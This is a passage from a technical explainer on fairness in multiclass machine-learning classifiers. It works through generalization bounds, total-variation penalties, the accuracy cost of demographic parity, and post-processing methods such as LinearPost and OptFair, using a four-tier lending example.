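- HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is a measure of dependence closely related to distance covariance.
- Prejudice Remover penalizes mutual information.

For each training-set size, Laakom and colleagues drew 21 samples and split each into training and test halves in 50 ways, for 1,050 runs per data point. With gender as the sensitive attribute, all four networks were less fair on test data than on training data, especially when the training set was small. Compared with no penalty, some penalties reduced this gap slightly, while others increased it, in some cases doubling it.

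### A limit on the error

The bound combines the group sizes with I, the mutual information between the trained model and its training data. A model that ignored its data would have I = 0 and could not overfit. For a training set of n people, treating the group sizes as known, the bound is

error ≤ √( (n/2) · (1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2))² · I ).

With 1,000 people in two equal groups and I = 1 nat, the error is at most 0.09. If one group has 900 people and the other 100, the bound rises to 0.24. The true classes do not appear in the bound because demographic parity does not involve them.

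The published proof has a gap. It bounds the variance of the disparity and then applies Hoeffding's lemma, which needs a bound on the range, and a low variance does not rule out rare large values. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions that no single data point can change much, repairs the proof when the group sizes are fixed in advance.

It also gives a better bound. The published argument allows for replacing a member of A with a member of B, which changes both averages. With fixed group sizes, a replacement comes from the same group and changes only that group's average, so

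error ≤ √( ½ · I · (1/n_A + 1/n_B) ).

The two limits in the example drop to 0.045 and 0.075. Unequal groups still make overfitting worse, but by much less than the published formula suggests.

Nobody can compute I for a large neural network, which may have millions of weights. Laakom and colleagues therefore derive a version that needs only the disparities. They put people in pairs and flip a coin for each pair to decide who goes into the training half and who goes into the test half. The information term then measures how much information the difference in disparity between the halves gives about which half the model trained on. There are only two options, so this term is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With 1,000 training examples in two equal groups, the bound therefore cannot exceed 0.15. On COMPAS, the bound rose almost linearly with the observed error.

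Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* that a developer can use such a bound to check a finished model but not to train one. Their method minimizes a bound on accuracy and fairness during training, but it covers only yes/no decisions and two groups.

### Balancing the batches

Because the bound is lowest when the groups are the same size, Laakom and colleagues tried drawing half of every training batch from each group. The table shows the disparity on COMPAS test data for the smallest and largest training sets.

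| Penalty and attribute | 250 people, ordinary batches | 250 people, balanced | 2,500 people, ordinary batches | 2,500 people, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP, gender | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| HSIC, gender | 0.101 | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.008 |
| Prejudice Remover, gender | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.126 |
| DiffDP, race | 0.053 | 0.045 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| HSIC, race | 0.088 | 0.069 | 0.055 | 0.016 |
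| Prejudice Remover, race | 0.159 | 0.144 | 0.151 | 0.142 |

Balancing helped in every case and takes almost no extra effort, so it is worth trying. But the paper's caption overstates the benefit by calling it a consistent order-of-magnitude reduction. Only HSIC with gender improved more than tenfold, and Prejudice Remover hardly changed. On Adult, with 7,500 to 20,000 training examples, balancing reduced the disparity by a factor of 1.3 to about 5.

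Laakom and colleagues treat these results as support for their theory, but the pattern suggests an explanation other than overfitting. Balanced batches repeat people from the smaller group more often but add no one to it, so the group sizes in the bound stay the same. On COMPAS, balancing also helped DiffDP and HSIC more with 2,500 people than with 250, whereas overfitting should shrink as the training set grows. With ordinary batches and gender as the attribute, HSIC left a disparity of about 0.10 at every training-set size, which looks more like the result of a weak penalty than of overfitting.

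Balancing the groups strengthens the HSIC penalty because HSIC, like distance covariance, shrinks when one group is small. Going from an 80/20 split to a 50/50 split makes the penalty for the same disparity about 2.4 times as large. DiffDP doesn't depend on group size in this way, but balancing makes its estimate steadier. In a batch of 100 people, the variance of the estimated gap is about a third lower with a 50/50 split than with an 80/20 split.

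### Four classes

For equalized odds with yes/no outcomes, Laakom and colleagues compute the gap between the groups separately for each true class and add the two gaps together. They note that researchers have no agreed loss for more classes, and they choose total variation. For true class j,

TVⱼ = ½ Σₖ |P(Ŷ = k | G = A, Y = j) − P(Ŷ = k | G = B, Y = j)|,

and the loss is the sum of TVⱼ over all true classes. They describe this as aligned with the definition of Denis and colleagues, but that definition takes the largest class gap and concerns demographic parity.

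The loss covers every entry of the two confusion matrices, so it includes differences that don't show up in the correct rates. For example, the lender that is right 70% of the time in every tier places misjudged applicants too low in group A and too high in group B. The TV is 0.30 for applicants who merit a small loan, 0.30 for those who merit a standard loan, and zero for the other two true classes. The loss is therefore 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 4.

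Each true class counts equally in the sum, however rare it is, whereas conditional mutual information weights each class by its frequency. Equal weighting protects people in rare classes better, but those classes also have the least data.

To estimate the loss, a developer counts the members of each group in each true class and the decisions they received. Suppose 100 applicants in A and 20 in B merit a standard loan:

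| Decision | Count in A | Count in B | Count ÷ 102 in A | Count ÷ 22 in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 40 | 6 | 0.392 | 0.273 | 0.119 |
| Small | 30 | 4 | 0.294 | 0.182 | 0.112 |
| Standard | 20 | 6 | 0.196 | 0.273 | −0.077 |
| Premium | 10 | 4 | 0.098 | 0.182 | −0.084 |

Half the sum of the absolute differences is 0.196. Dividing by 100 and 20 instead gives exactly 0.20, so the extra 2 in each denominator makes little difference here.

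It does more harm when the groups are treated identically. If the counts in B were 8, 6, 4 and 2, both groups would have the same rates, but the estimated TV would be 0.036. This is because the estimated rates add up to 100/102 = 0.980 in A and 20/22 = 0.909 in B, rather than to one, and half the difference is 0.036. If all four true classes had these group sizes, a lender with no disparity would have a loss of 0.14.

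The remedy is to divide by the actual group sizes and leave out any true class in which one group has no members. A report should then list the omitted classes, because omitting a class does not show that the classifier treats the groups equally in it.

### Does the number of classes matter?

Laakom and colleagues state that the number of classes does not affect their bound, because changing one person can change the loss by only a limited amount. Suppose the lender changes its decision about one of the 20 applicants in B from refusal to a premium loan. The estimated refusal rate falls by 1/22 and the premium rate rises by the same amount. The other rates stay the same whether the lender has four tiers or forty. The TV is half the sum of the absolute differences in rates, so it changes by at most 1/22, or 0.045. For one of the 100 applicants in A, the maximum change is 1/102, or 0.010.

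Replacing a person with someone of a different group or true class affects two cells, where a cell is the set of people who share a group and a true class. One cell loses a member and another gains one. The loss then moves by at most

2 / (n_min + 2),

where n_min is the size of the smallest cell. This step is correct, and K does not appear in it. Inserting it into the general argument gives the bound

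error ≤ √( 2n · I ) / (n_min + 2),

again treating the sizes as known.

But K still matters through n_min, because spreading the same number of people over more classes leaves fewer in each cell. The next table assumes 10,000 people, two groups of equal size, equally common true classes and I = 1 nat.

| Classes | People per cell | Bound on the summed loss | Bound on the average over true classes |
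|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.057 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 1,250 | 0.113 | 0.028 |
| 8 | 625 | 0.226 | 0.028 |
| 28 | 179 | 0.783 | 0.028 |

For the loss that Laakom and colleagues define, the bound grows in proportion to the number of classes. The loss can also grow, since a TV of 0.10 in every true class adds up to 0.40 with four classes and 2.8 with 28. Averaging over the true classes removes both effects, so the claim holds for an averaged loss when all cells are the same size and the model retains the same amount of information. A developer comparing classifiers with different numbers of classes should use the average.

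In real data, classes are rarely equally common. Suppose B makes up 20% of the 10,000 people, one of the four true classes contains 1% of each group, and the other three are equally common. The smallest cell then has 20 people, and the bound is 6.4, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 4.

Much of this comes from the proof, which treats everyone as if they belonged to the smallest cell. The correction for fixed group sizes works here as well. If the size of every cell is fixed, then

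error ≤ √( ½ · I · Σ 1/n_cell ),

where the sum runs over all combinations of group and true class. In the uneven example the limit falls from 6.4 to 0.18. The 20-person cell still supplies almost three quarters of the sum, so the best way to tighten the guarantee is to collect more data on that cell.

The claim also depends on an unusual definition of a model's population disparity. Laakom and colleagues define it as the average estimate from a fresh sample of the same size, not as the actual disparity in the population. Chance differences raise such estimates, even for a perfectly fair classifier, and raise them more when there are many classes. Because this raises both the training estimate and the fresh one, the effect largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

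Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, compare the training sample with the population itself, and in their result the number of classes does appear. They study demographic parity and look at the joint distribution of group and predicted class. With K classes and R groups, the absolute errors in its estimated probabilities add up, on average, to at most

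K · R · √( (I + ln 2) / 2n ).

For 10,000 people, two groups and I = 1 nat, this is 0.07 with four classes and 0.52 with 28. Zamani and colleagues acknowledge that the factor K · R can be larger than necessary. For a classifier chosen without looking at the data, the total error is on average at most √(KR/n), which is 0.03 with four classes and 0.07 with 28. This bound grows only with the square root of the number of classes.

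They also translate the result into mutual information, where the guarantee is much weaker. In the same example with four classes, the mutual information in the population could exceed the training value by up to 0.58 nats. Mutual information can be at most 0.69 nats for two groups of equal size, so the guarantee rules out very little. Merging classes tightens the guarantee but, as they note, may change what the fairness condition means.

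Laakom and colleagues tested only yes/no tasks, so no experiment settles how much of this matters in practice. In *Fair Domain Generalization*, Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) derive bounds for several classes and groups, and test a method based on those bounds on image and text data. But they study a different risk, that new people come from a different population than the training data.

### Training on the loss

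We can evaluate a finished model with the count-based estimate, but we can't train a model with it, because final decisions provide no useful gradient. MIFair uses probabilities for the same reason. *A Differentiable Distance Approximation for Fairer Image Classification* (2022) describes this problem for accuracy, whose gradient is undefined when two classes tie for the highest score. Laakom and colleagues describe penalties such as DiffDP as differentiable substitutes for measures that cannot be optimized directly.

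The usual substitute is the average predicted probability. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses it in demographic parity and equalized odds penalties for yes/no outcomes, recomputed in each batch. For the total-variation loss, the developer averages each predicted class's probability separately for groups A and B within each true class, then takes half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' averages. The penalty is the sum or average of these results over the true classes, multiplied by a weight λ.

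The extra 2 in the denominators should go, because in training it hides real disparities. Suppose a batch contains ten members of A and two of B from one true class. Their average probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in A and 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0 in B, so the TV is 0.30. With denominators of 12 and 4, the estimate is 0.17. Two groups with identical averages would get the same estimate, and it is the lowest possible with these group sizes, so the penalty would not push the classifier to close the gap.

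### When probabilities match but decisions differ

In their paper on *fairret*, a framework for adding fairness penalties to a training loss, Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) warn that statistics computed from probabilities only approximate the fairness of final decisions. The difference can be large, as in the next example, where everyone merits a standard loan and the lender gives each applicant the tier with the highest probability.

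| Applicants | Refused | Small | Standard | Premium | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | Standard |
| Half of B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | Standard |
| Other half of B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | Small |
| Average in B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | – |

The averages are identical, so the penalty is zero. But everyone in A gets the loan they merit, while half of B gets a smaller one. The total variation distance between the two groups' decisions is 0.50.

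The penalty can also be positive when the decisions show no disparity. If everyone in A had a probability of 0.9 for a standard loan and 0.1 for a small one, and everyone in B had the probabilities shown for A in the table, all applicants would get a standard loan, but the TV would still be 0.40. Training would then change how confident the model is about each group, perhaps reducing accuracy, without making any decision fairer.

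A developer can bring the two closer by sharpening the probabilities before averaging them. If each probability in the table is raised to the tenth power and each person's probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the penalty rises from 0 to 0.40. But sharpening pushes the probabilities close to 0 or 1 for anyone with one clearly highest probability, so the gradient comes almost entirely from people near a tie. Buyl and colleagues describe the same trade-off between a faithful measure and a useful gradient.

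The lender could instead draw each decision at random from the person's probabilities. Each group's expected rates would then equal its average probabilities, so groups with equal averages would be treated equally in expectation. In the example, half of each group would get a standard loan on average. This would reduce accuracy in group A, where everyone had been getting the right loan, and two applicants with the same record could get different decisions. Whichever rule the lender uses, it should check the finished model by applying the loss to the actual decisions.

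### The absolute value near zero

Total variation sums the absolute values of gaps, while distance covariance uses squared gaps. The gradient of a squared gap shrinks as the gap closes, but the gradient of an absolute gap has the same magnitude at 0.001 as at 0.1 and changes only in sign when the gap crosses zero.

A moderate weight can therefore close a gap completely. Suppose the prediction error rises by (D − 0.2)² when training moves a gap D away from its unpenalized value of 0.2. With a penalty of λ|D|, the total loss is lowest at D = 0.2 − λ/2, which reaches zero at λ = 0.4. With a penalty of λD², it is lowest at D = 0.2/(1 + λ), which is still 0.14 at λ = 0.4 and falls to 0.01 only at λ = 19.

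The constant strength also makes training less stable. If each step moves the gap by 0.03, a gap of 0.01 becomes −0.02, then 0.01 again, and keeps alternating. Gradually shrinking the steps during training reduces the problem.

The sign of a small gap is also hard to estimate from a small batch. Suppose a batch has 100 people from A and 20 from B in one true class, and the probabilities of a small loan have a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group. If the true gap is 0.01, its estimate has a standard error of about 0.05, and the sign is right in only about 58% of batches. In the other 42% or so, the penalty pushes the model in the wrong direction at full strength. A squared penalty would also push the wrong way in those batches, but less strongly when the estimated gap is small.

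Developers can smooth out the kink by replacing |D| with √(D² + s²), where s is a small constant. With s = 0.01, the gradient is almost at full strength for a gap of 0.1, at about 70% for a gap of 0.01 and at 10% for a gap of 0.001. The model no longer closes gaps exactly, but differences that are mostly noise affect it less.

Buyl and colleagues vary the penalty in two other ways, both for yes/no classifiers. They offer a smooth version of the maximum gap, since fairness audits often report only the worst gap. They also divide each group's rate by the overall rate, so that a model cannot lower the penalty just by approving fewer people. In a multiclass loss, this division would give rare outcomes more weight. For the four-tier lender with gaps of 0.10 in every tier, plain total variation counts every gap equally. With the division, the premium gap would count more than twice as much as the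 refusal gap, because the overall rate is 0.15 for premium and 0.35 for refusals.

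## Total variation and the accuracy that parity costs

Closing the gap between groups usually reduces accuracy, whether the developer uses a training penalty, a constraint or post-processing. Some of the loss may come from a weak method, but some is unavoidable with any method. In the simplest case, where a person's record and group fully determine their true class, total variation gives the exact size of the unavoidable loss.

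### When the record determines the true class

Zhao and Gordon (2022), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a lower limit on the errors of any classifier that satisfies demographic parity. Let p_A and p_B be the true class shares in two groups, and let err_A and err_B be the fractions of each group that the classifier puts in the wrong class. Then

err_A + err_B ≥ TV(p_A, p_B).

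The proof has three steps.

1. A group's error rate is at least the TV between its true shares and its predicted shares. If 40% of A merit refusal and the lender refuses only 35% of A, at least 5% of A merit refusal and get something else. Adding up these shortfalls over the tiers gives the TV, and no one counts twice because each person merits only one tier.
2. Under demographic parity, both groups have the same predicted shares, q. So err_A ≥ TV(p_A, q) and err_B ≥ TV(q, p_B).
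3. TV obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from p_A to p_B by way of q is never shorter than going directly. The two error rates therefore add up to at least TV(p_A, p_B).

Suppose the four-tier lender's original figures are the shares of each group that merit each tier. The TV between the groups is 0.20, so if the groups are the same size, the average error under demographic parity is at least 10%. A lender who knows everyone's group and true tier can achieve this minimum by giving both groups the shares halfway between p_A and p_B.

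| Tier | Merited in A | Merited in B | Given to both | Wrong decisions in A | Wrong decisions in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1 in 8 | None |
| Small | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 in 6 | None |
| Standard | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | None | 1 in 6 |
| Premium | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | None | 1 in 4 |

The last two columns give the fraction of wrong decisions among applicants who merit each tier. The lender picks the applicants who get these wrong decisions at random and moves them to the tiers that have too few people. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) gives this rule for any number of classes and groups. The rule violates equalized odds because everyone in A who merits a premium loan receives one, while a quarter of the applicants in B who merit one get something worse. The 10% figure is right only if the recorded tiers are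 correct. If the records understate what members of A can repay, some of the decisions counted as wrong are right.

The lender has some choice about which group bears the errors. The two groups' error rates add up to the same total for any target that lies between the groups' shares in every tier. Using B's true shares as the target, for example, would misplace 20% of A and nobody in B. If the groups differ in size, minimizing the average error across all applicants removes this choice. When B makes up a tenth of the applicants, A's own distribution is the target that minimizes this average. The average error is then only 2%, but all the errors fall on B, a fifth of whom get the wrong tier. Zhao and Gordon warn that average accuracy can hide a large loss in a small group, and their main result avoids this by counting both groups equally.

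With more groups, the lender has to find the common distribution q that is closest to all of them. Zhao and Gordon call this the TV-barycenter problem and solve it with a linear program. They prove that its solution is a lower limit on the sum of the groups' error rates, but show that a classifier can reach the limit only for two groups and two classes. Xian and colleagues prove the general case. If record and group determine the true class, the lowest possible average error under demographic parity is exactly

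min over q of Σₐ πₐ TV(pₐ, q),

where πₐ is group a's share of the population.

The best q can be one group's own distribution rather than a compromise between groups. Suppose a third group, C, has the same true shares as A, and all three groups are equally large. Using A's distribution as the target gives an average error of 6.7%, again all of it in B. Using the average of the three groups' shares instead would spread the errors across all three groups but raise the average error to 8.9%.

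A lender can lose less accuracy by accepting a small gap. If the largest class gap may be as high as α, the minimum average error in the original two-group example is 0.10 − α. Each percentage point of allowed gap lowers the minimum error by one percentage point until α reaches 0.10, where the correct decisions already satisfy the limit.

### When the labels are noisy

Even the best classifier makes mistakes, because records rarely determine the outcome. Two applicants with the same record may differ in what they can repay. In Kamishima and colleagues' Adult data, the true rates for men and women differed by 0.19, so under demographic parity the error rates for the two groups must sum to at least 0.19. But their logistic regression already misclassified 15% of people without any fairness penalty.

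The TV limit still holds for noisy labels, but it no longer gives the increase in error that parity causes over the best unconstrained classifier. Two examples from Xian and colleagues, each with two equally large groups and two classes, show that this increase can be smaller or larger than the TV-based value.

In one example, everyone in A belongs to class 1, while each member of B is equally likely to belong to class 1 or class 2, whatever their record. The TV between the true shares is 0.50. Yet a classifier that puts everyone in class 1 satisfies parity and is wrong about only half of B. No classifier can do better, so requiring parity does not reduce the best achievable accuracy.

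In the other example, a third of each group belongs to class 1, so the TV is zero. The records determine the class of everyone in A but give no information about class in B. The most accurate classifier labels everyone in A correctly and puts everyone in B in class 2, with an average error of 16.7%, but it violates parity. The best classifier that satisfies parity puts a random third of B in class 1, which raises the average error to 22.2%. This guessing in B is close to Dwork and colleagues' original objection to demographic parity.

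### The transport picture

Xian and colleagues find the exact loss of accuracy from parity under noise by treating classification as a transport problem. When a model outputs the true probability of each of three classes, each person's probabilities form a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one class. With four classes, the shape is a tetrahedron.

Assigning class k moves a person to corner k. The loss from this move is 1 − pₖ(x), the chance that the decision is wrong. For the applicant with scores of 0.36 for refusal, 0.22 for a small loan, 0.30 for a standard loan and 0.12 for a premium loan, the loss is 0.64 at the "refused" corner and 0.70 at the "standard" corner. Averaging these losses over all applicants gives the error rate.

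Demographic parity requires every group to end up with the same share of people at each corner. The lowest possible average error is therefore

min over q of Σₐ πₐ · ½W₁(rₐ, q).

Here rₐ is the distribution of points in group a, and W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least total movement that turns one distribution into another. The distance between two points is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, and half of it gives the cost 1 − pₖ(x). The best q is a Wasserstein barycenter, a distribution as close as possible to all the rₐ at once.

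Unlike an ordinary barycenter, this one can have mass only at the corners of the triangle, because a classifier must give each person a single class. The restriction matters even when the groups are identical. Without it, everyone could stay where they are and the distance would be zero, as if the lender could leave uncertain cases undecided. Because everyone must end up at a corner, the distance includes the mistakes that any classifier would make. The accuracy lost to parity is therefore the barycenter's value minus the error of the best unconstrained classifier.

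If the labels have no noise, everyone starts at a corner. Staying there costs 0, moving to another corner costs 1, and the formula reduces to the weighted sum of total variations.

### Turning the optimum into a method

The same picture leads to a post-processing method for any number of groups. Like the class shifts of Denis and colleagues, it needs only a trained model and a separate sample of people whose groups are known.

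1. Compute each sampled person's class probabilities.
2. Solve a linear program that decides which corner each person moves to, sometimes splitting one person between corners. It minimizes the total cost while keeping the groups' shares at every corner within α of each other.
3. For each group, find one adjustment per class that reproduces these moves, except for people on the boundary between two classes.
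4. Give each new person the class with the highest adjusted probability for their group.

Step 3 turns the solution for the sample into a rule for new people. This rule has the same form as the class shifts, and small random numbers again break ties. Xian and colleagues prove that the excess gap on new people shrinks roughly as √(K/n), where n is the number of sampled people in the smallest group.

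The experiments used Adult, crime rates in US communities, the BIOS task with 28 occupations, and ACSIncome, a newer version of Adult with about 1.66 million records. Where data were plentiful, the measured gap followed the chosen tolerance closely. On an ACSIncome task with five income bands and five racial groups, the gap did not reach zero, probably because the smallest groups had too few people.

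### Projecting the probabilities

The only competing method that Xian and colleagues found for several groups and classes was FairProjection, from *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* (Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues, 2022). It searches for probabilities that meet the fairness limits and have the smallest divergence from the model's original ones. For Kullback–Leibler divergence, the solution multiplies each class probability by a factor and rescales the results to add up to one. With invented factors of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 for the four tiers, the applicant's scores change from 0.36, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.12 to about 0.30, 0.21, 0.34 and 0.15, so a standard loan becomes the most likely outcome.

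FairProjection covers demographic parity, equalized odds and equal accuracy, and states each as a limit on a ratio. For demographic parity the limit is

|P(Ŷ = k | G = a) / P(Ŷ = k) − 1| ≤ α.

Dividing by each outcome's overall rate gives rare outcomes more weight, as one of Buyl and colleagues' penalties does. If the model doesn't receive the group as an input, a second classifier estimates the group from the record and the true class.

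The method runs in parallel, and Alghamdi and colleagues applied it to more than a million records from Brazil's national high school exam. But it has two weaknesses for a developer who wants accurate decisions. It aims to stay close to the original probabilities rather than to make few mistakes, and its limits apply to average probabilities rather than decisions. The training penalties share the second weakness. In tests by Xian and colleagues, their own method reached smaller gaps and better combinations of accuracy and parity, most clearly on BIOS.

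### When the group is unknown

The transport method adjusts scores separately for each group, so it requires knowing which group a new applicant belongs to. A lender may not have that information or may not be allowed to use it, and parity can then require a much larger loss of accuracy. Zhao and Gordon left open whether a classifier without access to group membership could still reach their limit, and the four-tier example shows that it sometimes cannot.

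If the record shows only an applicant's true tier, the lender has to treat members of A and B who merit the same tier alike. Under one of the best rules that satisfy parity, the lender refuses everyone who merits refusal or a standard loan and gives a small loan to everyone who merits a small or premium one. In both groups, 60% of applicants are refused and 40% get a small loan. The average error is 40%, compared with 10% when the lender knows the group. This rule also satisfies equalized odds, and no lender facing these true shares can meet both conditions exactly with a lower error.

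Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, extend the class adjustments to unknown groups. Their method, LinearPost, chooses the class with the highest value of

pₖ(x) − Σₐ P(G = a | x) · wₖₐ.

The weight wₖₐ is the adjustment for class k in group a, and a linear program finds all the weights. When the lender knows the applicant's group, one of the probabilities P(G = a | x) is 1 and the others are 0, so the adjustments reduce to the class shifts for known groups. Otherwise the applicant gets a blend of the groups' adjustments.

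For equalized odds, LinearPost treats each combination of group and true class as a separate group. A new applicant's true class is unknown, so the method needs an estimate of P(G = a, Y = j | x) even if the lender knows the group. With two groups and four tiers, there are eight combinations and 32 weights. For the 28 occupations in BIOS, the linear program has 3,136 fairness constraints.

Xian and Zhao compared LinearPost with other methods that don't need the group at prediction time. LinearPost gave the best trade-offs in most cases, especially on ACSIncome with five bands and on BIOS. Methods that build fairness into training were sometimes more accurate but mostly could not make the gaps as small. FairProjection ran out of memory on equalized odds with more than two classes. Giving LinearPost's underlying predictor the group as an input generally improved its accuracy and usually made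 the final gaps smaller.

### OptFair

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, presented a method called OptFair at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. It also works without the group at prediction time. For demographic parity, the optimal rule chooses the class with the highest value of

βₖ(x) = pₖ(x) + Σₐ λₖₐ (1 − P(G = a | x) / πₐ).

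The λₖₐ are the Lagrange multipliers on the fairness limits. A positive λₖₐ makes class k less likely for people who probably belong to group a and more likely for others. If groups A and B are equally large, the factor in brackets for a known member of A is −1 when a = A and +1 when a = B. For someone with a 70% chance of belonging to A, the factors are −0.4 and +0.4, and for someone with a 50% chance, both are zero.

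In the earlier example, the shifts subtract 0.06 from refusal and add 0.04 to a standard loan for members of A. The applicant with scores of 0.36 for refusal and 0.30 for a standard loan therefore gets the loan if the lender knows they belong to A. If the lender knows only that they have a 70% chance of belonging to A, they get only 40% of each shift, and refusal stays ahead by 0.336 to 0.316. To close the same gap between groups without knowing who belongs to which, the lender needs larger shifts, which cause more mistakes.

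This is the same rule as LinearPost's in different notation. The group probabilities add up to one, so setting

wₖₐ = λₖₐ/πₐ − Σ_b λₖ_b

turns one formula into the other. With exact parity and perfect estimates, the two methods have the same optimum. OptFair differs in how it handles ties, how it fits the prices, and in having a version for training.

To split people with tied scores between classes, LinearPost adds a small random number to each score, as Denis and colleagues do. OptFair instead adds an entropy term, which rewards the classifier for spreading its probability over several classes. The decision then becomes a random draw, with

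P(Ŷ = k | x) = exp(βₖ(x)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(βⱼ(x)/τ).

The constant τ sets the amount of randomness. Suppose an applicant's adjusted values are 0.30 for refusal, 0.18 for a small loan, 0.34 for a standard loan and 0.18 for a premium loan.

| τ | Refused | Small | Standard | Premium | Most accuracy the term can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 0% | 98% | 0% | 1.4 points |
| 0.1 | 32% | 10% | 48% | 10% | 13.9 points |

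The last column is τ ln K because entropy cannot exceed ln K. The entropy term also makes the function that determines the Lagrange multipliers smooth, so ordinary gradient methods can minimize it. A very small τ keeps almost all the accuracy, but in the bounds Zhang and colleagues prove, the effect of a limited sample grows as 1/τ. A developer who wants no randomness can pick the most likely class after fitting, at the risk of a slightly larger gap.

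In the version for training, the loss weights every class according to the person's true class, their group and the current multipliers on the fairness gaps. The algorithm periodically measures the gaps and updates the multipliers during training. Unlike GEG, a similar method by Boubekraoui and colleagues, OptFair keeps the weights of all the classes, so it can still treat some errors as worse than others.

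Zhang and colleagues tested both versions of OptFair on Adult and on three tasks with at least four classes, from ACSIncome, CelebA and the Brazilian exam data. They compared the post-processing version with FairProjection, LinearPost and FRAPPÉ, and the training version with four other methods, including adversarial training. They report better overall trade-offs for OptFair, with a clearer advantage for the training version. For demographic parity, an advantage over LinearPost cannot come from a better optimum, so it must come from estimation, tuning or how each method handles ties. They did not compare OptFair with methods that use the group at prediction time, such as the transport method and the class shifts of Denis and colleagues.

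Training for fairness and then post-processing generally gave results between those of the two methods used alone. In a few cases, such as equalized odds on Adult, the fairness constraint raised accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the removal of bias. However, a constraint cannot improve on the most accurate classifier, so the unconstrained model must have been less accurate than the best possible one.

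### How good the predictor has to be

All these rules are optimal only if the class probabilities are correct. If they are wrong, the consequences depend on whether the method has access to group membership.

When the groups are known, inaccurate scores make the transport method less accurate but don't affect parity, as with the class shifts. Xian and colleagues prove that the extra error is at most the average of Σₖ |p̂ₖ(x) − pₖ(x)|, where p̂ₖ(x) and pₖ(x) are the estimated and true probabilities of class k. If each of four probabilities is off by 0.02, the bound is 0.08, almost as large as the 0.10 that parity adds to the lender's error in the noise-free example.

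A weaker condition is calibration within each group, which requires that among members of a group with the same list of scores, the true classes occur at the rates the scores give. The method is then guaranteed to find only the best fair classifier that uses those scores, and the scores may contain very little information. Suppose a model gives every applicant their group's overall shares, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 in A and 0.30, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.20 in B. The model is perfectly calibrated, but the best decision is to refuse everyone, which satisfies parity and is wrong 65% of the time. Parity adds nothing to the error here, because the scores contain too little information to justify treating applicants differently. A small measured loss of accuracy from parity can therefore be a sign of a poor predictor.

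When group membership is unknown, errors in the estimated group probabilities can also break the fairness guarantee. Xian and Zhao bound the excess gap by twice the average error in a group's estimated probability divided by that group's share of the population, using the group for which this value is largest. An average error of 0.02 allows an excess gap of 0.08 when two groups each make up half the population, but 0.40 when one group makes up a tenth. Accuracy also becomes more sensitive to these errors as the tolerance shrinks, so a developer who uses a poor group predictor and insists on near-exact parity may lose much more accuracy than parity requires.

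Xian and Zhao prove that LinearPost can reach exact parity even if the group predictor cannot tell which group each person belongs to. It is enough that, among people with the same class scores and the same estimated group probabilities, those estimates match the actual mix of groups. In their experiments, calibrating the predictor first often improved fairness, accuracy or both, but not on every data set. OptFair's guarantees depend on the estimates of both class and group probabilities, so errors in either can increase its gap as well as its error rate.

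## How the measures agree, differ and behave on small samples

The four-tier lender has a largest class gap of 0.10, a total variation of 0.20, a mutual information of 0.022 nats and a distance correlation of 0.15. All four measures summarize the same eight rates, and all are based on comparing how often each combination of group and tier occurs with how often it would occur under demographic parity.

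### The common form

Let P(g, k) be the share of all applicants who belong to group g and receive tier k. Under demographic parity, this share would equal Q(g, k) = P(g)P(k). If the two groups are equally large, each of the lender's eight shares differs from the corresponding Q(g, k) by 0.025. The measures combine these eight differences in different ways.

Baharlouei, Patel and Razaviyayn (2023), in *f-FERM*, build a family of training penalties from one formula,

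D = Σ Q(g, k) · f( P(g, k) / Q(g, k) ),

where f is a convex function that is zero at 1. Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives mutual information, f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives a version of total variation, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared measure. Distance covariance with equally distant classes is Σ(P − Q)². It falls outside the formula because it does not divide by Q, but it compares the same two distributions.

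| Measure | How it combines the differences P − Q | Equal groups | B a tenth of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class gap | Largest absolute difference, divided by π_Aπ_B | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total variation | Sum of absolute differences, divided by 4π_Aπ_B | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mutual information | Σ P ln(P/Q) | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| Chi-squared | Σ (P − Q)²/Q | 0.044 | 0.018 |
| Distance correlation | Square root of Σ (P − Q)², after rescaling | 0.15 | 0.09 |

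The first two measures divide by the group shares π_A and π_B, so they do not change when one group is small. The version of total variation in *f-FERM* skips this division, so it falls from 0.10 for the lender with equal groups to 0.036 when B makes up a tenth of the applicants. As a penalty, it therefore protects small groups less than readers might expect from its name.

### The chi-squared measure

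Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, use the chi-squared measure as a training penalty in a method called FERMI. They call the measure exponential Rényi mutual information. For two groups it simplifies to

χ² = π_Aπ_B Σₖ Dₖ²/P(k),

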